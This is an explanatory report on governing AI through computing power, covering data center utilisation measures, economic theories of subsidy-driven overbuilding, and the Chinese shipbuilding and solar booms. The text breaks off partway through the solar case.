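# Subsidised data center construction and its consequences for governing AI through computing power

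## What does it mean to govern AI through computing power?

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. Officials can track compute, influence who gets it, or restrict it. Compute comes from specialised chips, most of them in data centers.

Local and national governments also compete to attract data centers by offering tax breaks, cheap electricity, land, bonds, and compute vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for renting chips. This competition may hinder oversight, because many plans for overseeing AI assume that the chips that matter are in a few large sites that can be found, and a subsidy race could scatter chips over many sites or leave them unused.

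### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known kind, called GPUs (graphics processing units), and its H100 model is a common standard for comparison. The Chinese company Huawei makes a rival line called Ascend. Engineers mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in cabinets called racks, and wire the racks together into a cluster, a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one task. A data center is the building or campus that houses this equipment, with its power supply and cooling. Chinese officials call a data center equipped with AI chips an intelligent computing centre, which the Beijing Municipal Government's official glossary, *名词解释*, defines as a facility whose servers run on GPUs and similar chips.

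AI data centers are large industrial facilities. A machine with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking or cooling. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI.

The chips are used for both training and inference. In training, they process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. Thousands of chips must work together to train a leading model, because they have to keep exchanging results. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs for training and a few for running one copy of the finished model. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, makes a similar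 distinction for planners in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). It says that training a large foundation model takes a top-end cluster of ten thousand chips, while small and mid-sized centres can handle inference and train smaller models. A small centre may therefore be useful without helping to build the most advanced systems.

### Four properties of compute

Later proposals rely on an argument made in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that compute matters because the amount used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and using more has reliably produced more capable models. It also argues that compute is governable in a way that the other ingredients of AI are not, because data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone can copy, while chips are physical objects that only one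 user can occupy at a time. The paper concludes that governments can use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce rules against those who break them. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy.

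Four properties carry the second step, and they do not all depend on chips being gathered in few places.

Detectability depends on scale. Large clusters need buildings, power lines and cooling that an outsider can see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts studied satellite pictures of a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, and counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the fans alone they estimated a cooling capacity of about 210 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit on file. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute as of December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It looks for the largest sites first and can miss those under 100 megawatts. Very small clusters show no outward sign, since sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about as much power as a small workshop. *An International Agreement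 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and accepts that rounding up chips gets harder as the permitted quantity shrinks. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that training spread over many data centers, if it became practical, might also undermine detectability.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud company, which rents out chips over the internet, can close a customer's account or, as a last resort, shut off the chips. By contrast, the United States government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Excludability does not require large sites, since it holds even for a single chip, but it is more useful to a government when chips have few owners. In 2024 a handful of cloud companies held most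 of the data centers outside China that could train large models.

Quantifiability is a matter of arithmetic. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Suppose that 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of that peak. The total comes to

10,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Regulators can compare such a total with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. This run would exceed the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and fall short of the 10²⁶ in an American executive order of 2023, now defunct; Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give both figures. The H100 already carries counters for operations, memory traffic and power that regulators could adapt, as *Hardware-Level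 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Counting works chip by chip wherever the chips stand, although the total for a run split over five sites takes honest records from all five.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the initial bulk training of a model once made up 90–99% of its training compute. Developers now use a good deal of compute for other steps, such as generating artificial training data or teaching one model from another's outputs, and rules often don't count those steps toward the total.

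The last property, a concentrated supply chain, lies upstream of data centers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of those chips. Design is less of a bottleneck than it was. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data center GPUs at over 90%, but in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's own AI chips, equal in performance to two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Fabrication remains concentrated, and Barnett finds that a small number of plants still produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A government could register new chips as they leave the factory, however widely buyers then spread them. This would not cover chips already sold, which Barnett judges considerably harder to track.

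Location therefore matters most for finding chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verifying anything else about compute often requires first knowing where it is. It also argues that governments can rule out a secret project if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and can verify that those chips are doing something else.

### Idle, stranded, fragmented, dispersed

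People use several words for data centers that disappoint their builders, often as if they were interchangeable. They describe different conditions with different consequences.

Idle compute is chips or racks that have been built or installed but do no work. Stranded compute is capacity that cannot earn back its cost in its current location, whether or not it runs. Fragmented compute is capacity that is hard to use together because it is split among different owners, sizes or chip types. Dispersed compute is capacity spread over many sites, whoever owns it.

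A city with 8,000 chips might lose its only large tenant to bankruptcy, leaving the chips idle for a month. The chips were never stranded if another firm rents them the next month at a good price.

A site can also be stranded while running all day. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (Kingsley, 2026) models a one-megawatt deployment, using mostly assumed inputs. Recovering the capital would cost $16.7 million a year and running the site $2.4 million, but at the assumed price for its output the site would bring in only about $6 million. The owner would lose money every year but would lose more by switching off, so the chips would stay in use even though the investment would never be recovered.

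Three companies in one industrial park might each have 1,000 chips, one using Nvidia's, one Huawei's and one a third make. Every chip may be busy with small jobs, but nobody there can run a job that needs 3,000 chips. The park's computing power is fragmented, even though it is concentrated in one place. A single company with the same model of chip at five linked sites, all under one control system, has computing power that is dispersed but not fragmented.

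Engineers also use the term fragmentation for a problem inside a single cluster, where it can be measured. *Morphlux* (2025) defines an index for a rack as 1 − S/T, where T is the number of free chips and S is the largest group of them that the operator can give to one customer. With ten chips free and a largest usable group of three, the index is 0.7, which was also the worst value in the paper's experiment. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) examined ninety minutes on a busy shared cluster under six existing scheduling methods. Under all six, jobs stayed blocked the whole time, almost entirely because of fragmentation, even though there were more idle chips than the next job in the queue required. The paper's own method cut the blocking to about ten minutes by moving running jobs between machines to clear space. This works where one operator controls every machine, so it cannot help when the chips belong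 to rival cities.

Dispersal, divided ownership and idleness affect oversight in different ways. Dispersal makes sites harder to find. Divided ownership means a government must deal with more people before it can exclude anyone. Idleness has neither effect, but it makes a count of chips a poor measure of how much AI work is going on.

### How much of a data center is in use

"Utilisation" has more than one meaning, so one site can truthfully report very different rates. For example, a center might be planned for 1,000 racks of 16 chips each, or 16,000 chips. If its owners have filled half the racks, 8,000 chips are in place.

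| Measure | What it compares | Result at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | Racks in use against racks built | 500 of 1,000: 50% |
| Machines switched on | Chips with power against chips installed | 7,200 of 8,000: 90% |
| Chips busy | Chips computing, on average, against chips installed | 2,400 of 8,000: 30% |
| Useful work | Arithmetic done for AI models against the peak of all installed chips | 12%, if busy chips reach 40% of peak |
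| Capacity sold | Card-hours paid for against card-hours on offer | 60% |

A card-hour is one AI chip available or working for one hour. Multiplying the share of racks filled (50%) by the share of installed chips that are busy (30%) shows that 15% of the planned capacity is in use, a figure that is not among the five rates in the table. This works because the second rate counts only chips in the filled racks. Multiplying the 60% sold by the 30% busy would be meaningless, since the busy chips are largely the sold ones.

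Of the 16,000 planned chips, 8,000 do not exist and another 5,600 are installed but idle, which together account for the missing 85%. An idle chip wastes more money than an empty rack, because Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing equipment requires $26 billion of servers and networking but only $12 billion of construction. The difference matters even more for oversight, since somebody could start training a model on the 5,600 idle chips tomorrow, while the empty racks would need chips first. Satellite images may not show whether racks are empty or hold idle chips if the builder installed all the cooling at the start.

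Chinese official sources rely on the first measure, which counts a rack as filled whether or not its machines ever run. The Beijing glossary defines a data center's utilisation rate as racks in actual use divided by total racks. The questionnaire for a national survey of compute that Beijing ordered in 2025 covered the rack-fill rate and the number of chips, among much else, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025).

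How busy a chip appears depends on what is measured. A scheduler may assign eight chips to a job that spends its time waiting for data, so *Kant* (2025), which describes a scheduling system for large clusters, distinguishes the share of chips assigned from the share computing. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) offers a working rule that a GPU is idle if its use stays below 5% for thirty minutes. But the usual meter on Nvidia chips registers only whether anything is running, so a chip with one of its 108 processing units at work can show 100%. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, took finer readings ten times a second on a university cluster of 319 GPUs over ten days in 2024. Average compute use was 29%, while jobs that requested more than one GPU waited a median of two days to start. Low use therefore does not prove that a place has more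 chips than it needs, because users may be queuing for chips that others have reserved but barely use.

Useful work is a stricter measure still. Engineers divide the arithmetic that a model's training strictly requires by the most that the chips could have done in the time, a ratio called model FLOPs utilisation. It never gets near 100%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, puts the healthy range at 35–50%, which is a fairer comparison for the 12% in the table. A two-week review of training on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters found an average of about 20%, and only a fifth of the workloads reported the figure at all. The software for one job on 288 GPUs miscounted the model's operations and reported 54%, when the counters on the chips showed 26%. Even the world's largest designer of AI chips had only a partial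 view of its own machines, so the claim that compute is easy to measure holds better for chips than for the work they do.

The share of capacity sold can be higher or lower than the share of chips in use, because customers pay for hours they leave unused and owners run their own jobs without billing anyone. The share sold should not be expected to reach 100%. In Kingsley's model, the owner schedules work on 85% of capacity and keeps 12% of that in reserve for bursts of demand. Further losses come from poorly packed work, maintenance, late answers and rejected answers. Each loss is modest, but they compound, leaving billable output at 59.6% of what the hardware could produce. Kingsley calls the reserve "stranded", using the word more loosely than above, though the reserve is more like the empty beds a hospital keeps for emergencies.

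Two questions need separate answers. Does competition among governments to subsidise data centers leave more compute idle or fragmented than would be expected in any young industry? If so, does that make advanced AI harder to oversee?

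## Why would competing governments build more data centers than they need?

Few governments expect the data centers they pay for to stand empty, but economists have several explanations of how reasonable decisions by separate cities, firms and officials can add up to more capacity than customers want. Most of these explanations predate the AI boom and come from studies of car plants, steelworks and Chinese local politics, so they can only indicate what might happen with computing power.

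### Ten cities, one market

Suppose a country needs 100 units of compute and ten cities hope to supply it. Each city expects to win a quarter of the market, so it builds 25 units. Together they build 250 units, at most 40% of which can be in use. No city could tell from its own plan that the ten plans together would exceed demand.

If a unit of data center capacity costs 1 to build and earns 2 over its life when always in use, its builder breaks even at 50% use. At 40% use the unit earns only 0.8, so a builder who foresaw this would not build. If the city pays 40% of the construction cost, the builder pays only 0.6 and breaks even at 30% use. The same builder, with the same accurate forecast, now builds and makes 0.2 on each unit.

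Across the country, the 250 units cost 250 and earn 200. The cities spend 100, of which builders keep 50 as profit and the other 50 is lost. One hundred units would have served the same customers and left a surplus of 100.

The total could go higher than 250. If customers spread themselves evenly over whatever capacity exists, and the price holds, builders will keep adding units until use falls to the break-even rate. They stop at 200 units without a subsidy and at about 333 with one. Even unsubsidised builders build twice what is needed, because a new unit earns money by taking customers from older ones. A falling price would stop them sooner. If the glut cut a unit's earnings from 2 to 1.25, even a subsidised builder would need 48% use to break even.

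Better information would cure the cities' mistaken forecasts. It would not remove the glut that the subsidy makes profitable.

### What the subsidy pays for

A government can pay a firm to choose one location over another, to build data center capacity, or to use it. These payments affect the country's total capacity differently.

Payments for location mainly move projects. Suppose four firms have each decided to build 25 units and the ten cities bid for them. Whatever the cities pay, the country ends up with 100 units. Payments for building, such as grants, cheap land or low-interest bonds, can create a surplus because the builder receives them whether or not customers come. A tax exemption on servers, common in American states, has both effects because it draws a project across a border and makes every server cheaper.

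Payments for use raise the utilisation rate, and an empty center receives nothing. If compute vouchers lifted demand from 100 units to 150, 60% of the 250 units would be in use instead of 40%. Vouchers can still encourage construction if builders count on them in advance. If they raise a unit's earnings from 2 to 2.5, break-even use drops to 40%, and the 250 units become just viable without a construction grant. A city that accepts its vouchers only at its own centers also takes some customers from its neighbours. Large discounts also lead customers to run jobs they would never have paid full price for, so higher use does not always make a center more valuable.

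### Bidding for a project

The most detailed model of governments bidding against each other concerns American states. *Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) treats the contest as an English auction, in which bids are open and rising. A firm that has decided to build draws up a shortlist of places and tells each government what the others are offering. It then picks the place with the highest total of profit and subsidy. The winning government has to offer just enough for that total to match the runner-up's.

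Bidding of this kind can improve siting. For example, a plant might earn its owner 10 more in Place A than in Place B. A values the plant at 5, while B, which has spare power and few jobs, values it at 30. Without subsidies, the firm goes to A, and the joint gain to the firm and A is 15. With bidding, A can offer up to 5, so B must offer 15 to outweigh both that bid and the extra 10 the firm would earn in A. The firm goes to B, and the joint gain is 30. But if B has overestimated the plant's value, and it is worth only 8 to B, the joint gain is 8 and B loses 7.

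Slattery applied the model to about 400 deals between 2002 and 2017, in which the average firm promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years. According to *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery's own summary of the work in Microeconomic Insights, about half of the firms would have chosen a different state without subsidies, and total welfare (firms' profits plus the value that states place on winning) would have been about 4% lower. The states paid $40 billion for gains to themselves of $13 billion, so the firms received more than the whole benefit.

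The 4% gain depends heavily on the assumption that each state correctly anticipates what a firm will be worth to it. Under that assumption, competition cannot make siting worse, as Slattery (2022) explains in an earlier draft of *Bidding for Firms*. Slight over-optimism among the states would wipe out the gain, and a cautious allowance for the consultants whom firms hire to run these contests reduces it from 4.3% to 1.2%. States whose governors face re-election also bid more than those with term-limited governors, which suggests that bids partly reflect what a plant is worth to a politician.

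According to Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, politicians gain publicity when a plant arrives, while taxpayers bear the cost through higher taxes or reduced public services. They find that attracting a firm brings some direct job gains, but they find no strong evidence of wider local growth. The evidence is also mixed on how many subsidised firms would have come without the subsidy.

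None of this explains overbuilding, because the auction model starts with a firm that has already decided to build. The model can explain why states overpay or why a project is built in an odd place, but not why eleven data centers are built where ten would do. A subsidy can cause overbuilding only if it changes a firm's decision to build.

### Too many entrants

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) compares the number of firms that enter a market when anyone may with the number that would be best. Identical firms each pay a fixed set-up cost, K, and then compete. The proof assumes that total output rises with the number of firms, up to some limit; that each firm's output falls as more enter ("business stealing"); and that the price never drops below the cost of producing one more unit.

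Under these conditions, one more firm changes total surplus by

W′(N) = π + N × (P − c′) × dq/dN,

where N is the number of firms, π is one firm's profit, P − c′ is the gap between the price and the cost of one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each existing firm's output. That last quantity is negative. Firms keep entering until π reaches zero, but at that number the rest of the expression is still below zero wherever the price exceeds the cost of another unit. The last firms to enter have therefore made society worse off, although each of them covered its costs.

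The excess can be large. With a straight-line demand curve and firms that each choose a quantity in response to their rivals, the number that enter (Nᵉ) and the best number (N*) obey (Nᵉ + 1)² = (N* + 1)³. Seven firms enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. The loss is 7.8% of the surplus that the market could have produced in the first case and 3.8% in the second, which is milder than the number of extra firms might suggest. A subsidy makes the excess worse. If governments paid 40% of the set-up cost in the three-firm case, nine firms would enter instead of seven. Mankiw and Whinston suggest a tax or licence fee on entry to such a market, the opposite of a subsidy.

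Firms in this model sell everything they produce, so no capacity stands idle. With seven firms instead of three, each produces half as much, and total output is only a sixth higher. If compute behaves this way, the result is many small data centers, each with its own power connection, cooling plant and staff, instead of a few large ones. This fragmentation could matter more for training than idle capacity does, because operators can use idle chips later but cannot easily combine small centers into one cluster.

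Some of the theorem's limits may apply to data centers. The theorem assumes all firms sell the same thing. When customers value variety, a newcomer brings benefits it cannot charge for, and there may be too few firms. Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero, in *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms*, give an example in which too few firms enter simply because the firms differ. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) proves that there are always too few entrants when each newcomer leads existing firms to produce more, as might happen if the first data center in a region attracts the power lines and technicians that later ones need.

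*Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* extends the model to a market where demand may turn out low. It finds that if firms can recover some of their set-up costs, too few leave when demand is low, or at best the right number. A surplus may therefore persist after firms learn that they overestimated demand.

### Waves of investment

In the ten-city example, the cities misjudged their share of the market. Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, has explained how overcapacity can arise without such misjudgement. Lin, Wu and Xing (2010), in *“潮涌现象”与产能过剩的形成机制*, assume that every firm knows future demand and the future price, but not how many others are building at the same time.

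The firms choose their capacity first and sell later, sharing demand equally. One more unit of capacity costs c and earns the price, p, only if few enough rivals turn up for the firm to fill it. Each firm therefore builds until p times the chance of filling the last unit equals c. That chance is then c/p, so the chance that the industry as a whole has too much capacity is roughly 1 − c/p. With the ten cities' numbers, a cost of 1 and a price of 2, this is 50%. A subsidy of 40% of cost raises it to 70%.

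The formula implies that an industry is more likely to overbuild the more profitable it looks. In a fuller version, where the price falls as output rises, higher building costs reduce both the likelihood and the depth of a glut. Higher demand has no clear effect on the likelihood unless it also draws in more firms.

The main example is China's heavy industry in the early 2000s. The number of aluminium smelting companies rose from 53 in 1995 to 147 at the end of 2003. In steelmaking, projects with central approval made up less than a fifth of the new capacity after 2003. Nobody could easily tell how much competing capacity was being built. Investors correctly expected demand to grow, and it did until 2007 or 2008. Even so, ferroalloy plants ran at about half of capacity in 2005, and nearly half of the aluminium companies lost money that year.

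Lin and colleagues argue that these waves mostly affect developing countries, where everyone can see which industries come next because those industries have already succeeded in richer countries. They make an exception for the internet boom of the 1990s, when investors in rich countries also agreed on the next big thing. AI compute looks like another exception, since there is the same agreement in China and the United States about its prospects.

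Their main remedy is for governments to publish total investment, which they can see better than any firm can. Guo and Zheng (2019), in *新旧动能转换背景下传统产业潮涌现象的形成机制*, offer some support from traditional Chinese industries, where better information about capacity dampened investment waves, while local government intervention and banks' eagerness to lend contributed to them. Beijing's 2025 survey of compute could supply such information if the totals reached investors in time. Publishing them would do less to restrain a builder who can make money with only 30% of its capacity in use.

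### Officials' careers and other people's money

So far the builders have borne their own losses. In work published between 1979 and 1986, the Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state firms in socialist economies that did not bear theirs. A firm has a soft budget constraint when its managers expect the state to cover its losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. The idea assumes that the funder cannot credibly refuse a rescue. Managers who expect one worry less about costs and want to invest more than the returns could justify.

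Suppose a builder in one of the ten cities thinks a unit is equally likely to run at 60% or 20% use. It would earn 1.2 or 0.4, an average of 0.8 against a cost of 1, so a builder who bears the loss won't build. If the city promises to cover any loss, the builder makes 0.2 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so the builder goes ahead. No construction grant appears in any budget, so a count of official subsidies would miss the guarantee that caused the construction. Wu and Liu make a similar point in *Project Matching and Overcapacity in China*, which models how local governments and firms pair up on projects. They trace excess capacity mainly to a mismatch between what each side puts into a project and what it gets out.

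Officials who spend public money may also build to win favor with their superiors. Xueguang Zhou (2005), in *“逆向软预算约束”*, describes a "reverse" soft budget constraint, in which Chinese grassroots officials exceed their budgets by extracting money from the firms and residents under them. The officials want the money for expensive, visible projects that will impress superiors within a short term of office. Their superiors share the credit, so they have little reason to stop them.

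Li-An Zhou (2007), in *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究*, explains where such ambitions come from. On this account, Chinese officials of the same rank compete in a promotion contest, and superiors advance those whose areas grow fastest. Zhou credits the contest with much of China's rapid growth, and blames it for pulling officials away from other things that a government should do. Qiao (2013), in *我国官员晋升锦标赛机制*, lists the conditions that Zhou sets for the contest to work:

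- superiors control appointments;
- they have an objective measure of performance;
- they can separate and compare the contestants' results;
- contestants can influence those results;
- contestants cannot easily collude.

Because only relative rank counts, ten mayors may each build a data center although all ten would be better off with four in total. A mayor who holds back alone falls in the ranking, and the ban on collusion prevents the mayors from agreeing to build fewer. Construction also adds to local output in the year it happens, whether or not anyone uses the building later. The theory therefore predicts that cities will build similar things at the same time and favour whatever the mayors' superiors measure, which for data centers may be installed capacity.

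The evidence that economic growth helps officials win promotion is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that between 1979 and 1995, provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their provinces did well economically, and more likely to lose their posts if they did badly. *“政绩出官”可持续吗?* (Mei and Zhai, 2018) split the careers of mayors from 1982 to 2011 into three decades and found a statistically significant link only in the second. By the third, the relationship had turned slightly negative. *激励设计、上下级互动和政企关系* (Lian, 2013) cites other studies in which personal connections affected promotion but growth did not.

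Local governments can duplicate each other's data centres even if their leaders aren't really competing for promotion. In *地方领导干部激励机制的运作与绩效*, Zuo examined more than 600 rules for assessing local leaders and found no strong tie between meeting targets and promotion. Targets worked mainly as signals of what superiors wanted. If Beijing signals that it wants computing centres, hundreds of local governments may respond at once, even if nobody's career depends on it. This explanation seems safer to apply to the 2020s than one that assumes officials are promoted for meeting targets.

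Competition between governments does not always end in waste. Li-An Zhou (2018), in *“官场+市场”与中国增长故事*, argues that it works well when local firms must also survive in a market the official doesn't control, because failure there disciplines the official and shows what to correct. By that reasoning, a data center that rents chips to outside customers is less likely to be wasted than one whose builder, owner and main customer are all controlled by the same city government.

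### Waste or early building?

A low utilisation rate may just mean that the builders built ahead of demand. Suppose each unit in the ten-city example lasts four years and earns 0.5 for every year of full use. If demand stays at 100, a unit earns 0.8 and loses money. If demand grows by 50% a year, use of the 250 units climbs from 40% to 60%, then 90%, then 100%, and a unit earns 1.45 without any subsidy. Growth of about 15% a year would be enough to break even.

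Adding units year by year would be even more profitable, since none would sit idle. Building ahead makes sense only if waiting is costly, and with data centers it often is. If demand grows 50% a year, it rises from 100 to 225 in two years, roughly the time a large site can take to build. A country that ordered new capacity only after customers had started queuing would be turning away more than half of them by the time the site opened.

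But this argument applies better to buildings and power connections than to chips. Chips cost more, can be installed last, and lose value to newer models while they sit unused. A builder who is early on purpose should therefore have empty racks, and thousands of idle installed chips are harder to justify.

Whether a country has too much capacity also depends on which market is counted. Ma (2026) reported that Lin, whose theory explains Chinese gluts, rejects the charge that China's surge in car exports is a sign of overcapacity. Capacity that exceeds domestic needs is not surplus if foreigners want to buy it, and firms can sell compute across borders where the law allows.

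Wasteful duplication can also occur even when total investment is too low, according to Yang's model of government-led investment in *重复建设的政治经济学分析*. Ten cities might all build small inference centers while nobody builds the large training cluster the country needs. Some excess capacity may also be worth accepting. *Policy Gate, Wave Channels and Development Opportunities* argues that government support helps a country seize more opportunities but worsens excess capacity, so the best level of support is above zero.

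Several observations could help to tell early building from waste.

| What to observe | Early building | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the same sites as they age | Rises within a year or two | Stays low |
| What is idle | Mostly powered buildings without chips | Mostly installed chips |
| Rent per card-hour for one model of chip | Holds up as new sites open | Falls sharply while construction continues |
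| Customers | Many sign before construction | Owners look for them afterwards |
| New projects after a subsidy ends | Continue | Dry up |

The rent is the hardest of these to interpret because it also falls when better chips arrive. Tracking the same sites over time is more reliable than using a national average, because new sites lower the average every year in a growing industry.

Comparing subsidised sites with unsubsidised ones of the same age would help to show whether subsidies caused the excess capacity. If both were half empty, shared optimism would be the more likely cause. If the subsidised sites were emptier, subsidies might still not be the reason, since Slattery and Zidar find that poorer American places offer larger incentives, and a remote site might have struggled without any subsidy. A better test would be to follow one region through a change in its subsidy and check whether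 builders there began projects with fewer customers already committed.

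## What did earlier subsidised booms leave behind?

Economists estimate that Chinese shipyards gained much less than governments spent on them, while China's solar panel subsidies brought benefits worth more than they cost. Two older American booms, one in canals and railways and one in fibre-optic cable, ended long enough ago that we can see what happened to the surplus capacity. All four cases can be compared by who paid, how much capacity stood idle, how the industry consolidated, and whether later customers used what was left.

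### Chinese shipyards

Chinese yards built less than a tenth of the world's ships in 2000. Beijing named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010, and twelve provinces gave it similar status in theirs. Coastal governments offered cheap land and quick licences, and Jiangsu province set up banks to lend to shipyards. More than 30 new yards a year opened between 2006 and 2008, and many took orders while still under construction. Japan and South Korea, which had built their industries around a few large conglomerates, averaged about one new yard a year each. China's market share reached 53% by 2009, according to Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*. By then the financial crisis had cut demand for ships, and prices had collapsed.

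No public records show what governments spent. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates this spending from what the shipyards did. It uses quarterly orders and deliveries for 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014, and yearly accounts for the Chinese yards.

A yard takes on ships until the next one would cost more to build than it would sell for, so researchers can use its output to estimate its costs. Suppose data from before 2006 imply that a yard would build only five ships at a price of 100. After 2006 it builds seven at the same price, although the seventh should cost 120 to build. Researchers attribute the difference of 20 to a subsidy, after accounting for steel prices and the yard's size, age and location. They estimate subsidies for investing in a yard and for opening one in a similar way.

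By this estimate, subsidies totalled 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) from 2006 to 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. The three kinds of subsidy differed greatly in size and effect.

| Subsidy | Examples | Total, billion yuan | Extra profit per yuan, if used alone | Share going to yards of above-median efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap land, quick licences | 431 | 0.32 | 49% |
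| Production | Cheap steel, loans to ship buyers | 156 | 0.50 | 82% |
| Investment | Low-interest loans, faster tax write-offs | 37 | 0.74 | 68% |

The profit figures come from simulations that run to 2050 and count only the gains of Chinese yards. Together, the three subsidies returned 0.18 yuan per yuan spent, less than any of them did alone. Entry subsidies brought in weak yards, and the other two then helped keep those yards open.

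The $91 billion includes anything that lowered a yard's costs after 2006, even a shorter licensing procedure that may have cost the government nothing. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only grants, income tax concessions and cheap loans, and finds $21.3 billion for Chinese shipbuilders between 2010 and 2024. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Barwick and colleagues place 90% of the subsidies in the years 2006 to 2008, before the OECD's count begins. The remaining 10% averages about $1.8 billion a year, compared with $1.4 billion a year in the OECD's figures. The $91 billion therefore consists mostly of entry subsidies from the boom years, which are the hardest to check against any budget.

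In the simulations, 143 yards opened between 2006 and 2013 with subsidies, compared with 64 without. Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. For Chinese shipbuilding, this index fell from 1,200 in 2004, equivalent to about eight firms of equal size, to under 500 in 2013, equivalent to more than twenty. The simulations also suggest that output per unit of capital would have been 19% higher without the subsidies during the slump of 2009 to 2013.

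Subsidies explain only part of the idleness. Even in normal times, a yard takes orders for bulk carriers, the simplest large ships, in fewer than one in four quarters. The idle rate was 56% even among yards that existed before 2005, compared with 74% among newer ones. The subsidies made an already bad slump worse, mainly by adding yards that could not survive it.

About 70% of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would otherwise have built, an international case of the "business stealing" in Mankiw and Whinston's theorem. Lower prices saved the world's shipowners 290 billion yuan, but few of them were Chinese. China gained more from cheaper freight. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the larger fleet raised the country's trade by about 5%, or $144 billion a year, but they do not estimate how much of that increase was a welfare gain.

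Consolidation began in 2009, when Beijing stopped approving new yards. In 2013 it set standards for a "White List" of firms that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans, and it announced the first list in 2014. Concentrating support this way can work well. In the simulations, production and investment subsidies returned 71% when they went to the 56 most profitable yards, against 37% when every yard received them. But only 31 of those 56 yards were among the 56 White List firms studied, and the list favoured state-owned companies. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. The two largest state groups had split in 1999, and The Maritime Executive's *After Six Years, CSSC Completes its Megamerger With CSIC* (2025) reports that they became one company again in September 2025.

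Demand for ships has since returned, and investors have been buying closed yards to meet it. Chinese yards won 1,131 of the 1,481 ships ordered worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Shipyards Double Their New Order Volume in First Half of 2026* (2026). One of the closed yards, Nanjing Dongze, stopped building ships in 2017 and leased out its facilities. In 2025 a state-owned group took it over by agreeing to pay its creditors $33 million, and the yard launched a chemical tanker that December. More than a dozen Chinese yards have restarted in recent years, according to The Maritime Executive's *Bankrupt Chinese Yard Relaunches Under New Ownership* (2025). Lloyd's List's *China's Chishan Group enters shipbuilding with takeover of Baibuting yard* describes another that had been idle for over ten years.

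Much of the surplus shipbuilding capacity disappeared before demand caught up. iMarine News cites a count by the research firm Clarksons in which the number of active shipyards worldwide fell by two-thirds after 2010. By 2024 Clarksons was describing a shortage of yard space, but the OECD still listed "structural overcapacity" among the industry's problems in 2026. Chinese yards are reopening old docks and again adding new ones, which may create another surplus.

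### Chinese solar panels

Chinese cities backed solar manufacturing before Beijing took much interest in it. Until 2009 the industry produced for export with local government support, according to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. When European governments withdrew their subsidies for installing panels, China's central government created a home market to save the factories.

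The effects of these local subsidies are easier to study because some cities offered them and most did not. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) read every solar policy in a database of Chinese regulations and found 78 subsidies in 43 of the country's 358 cities by 2020. Sixty-one paid for installing panels, 27 paid for making them, and some did both. Hefei, for example, offered to pay 12% of the cost of a new production line. Twelve of the production subsidies also rewarded innovation.

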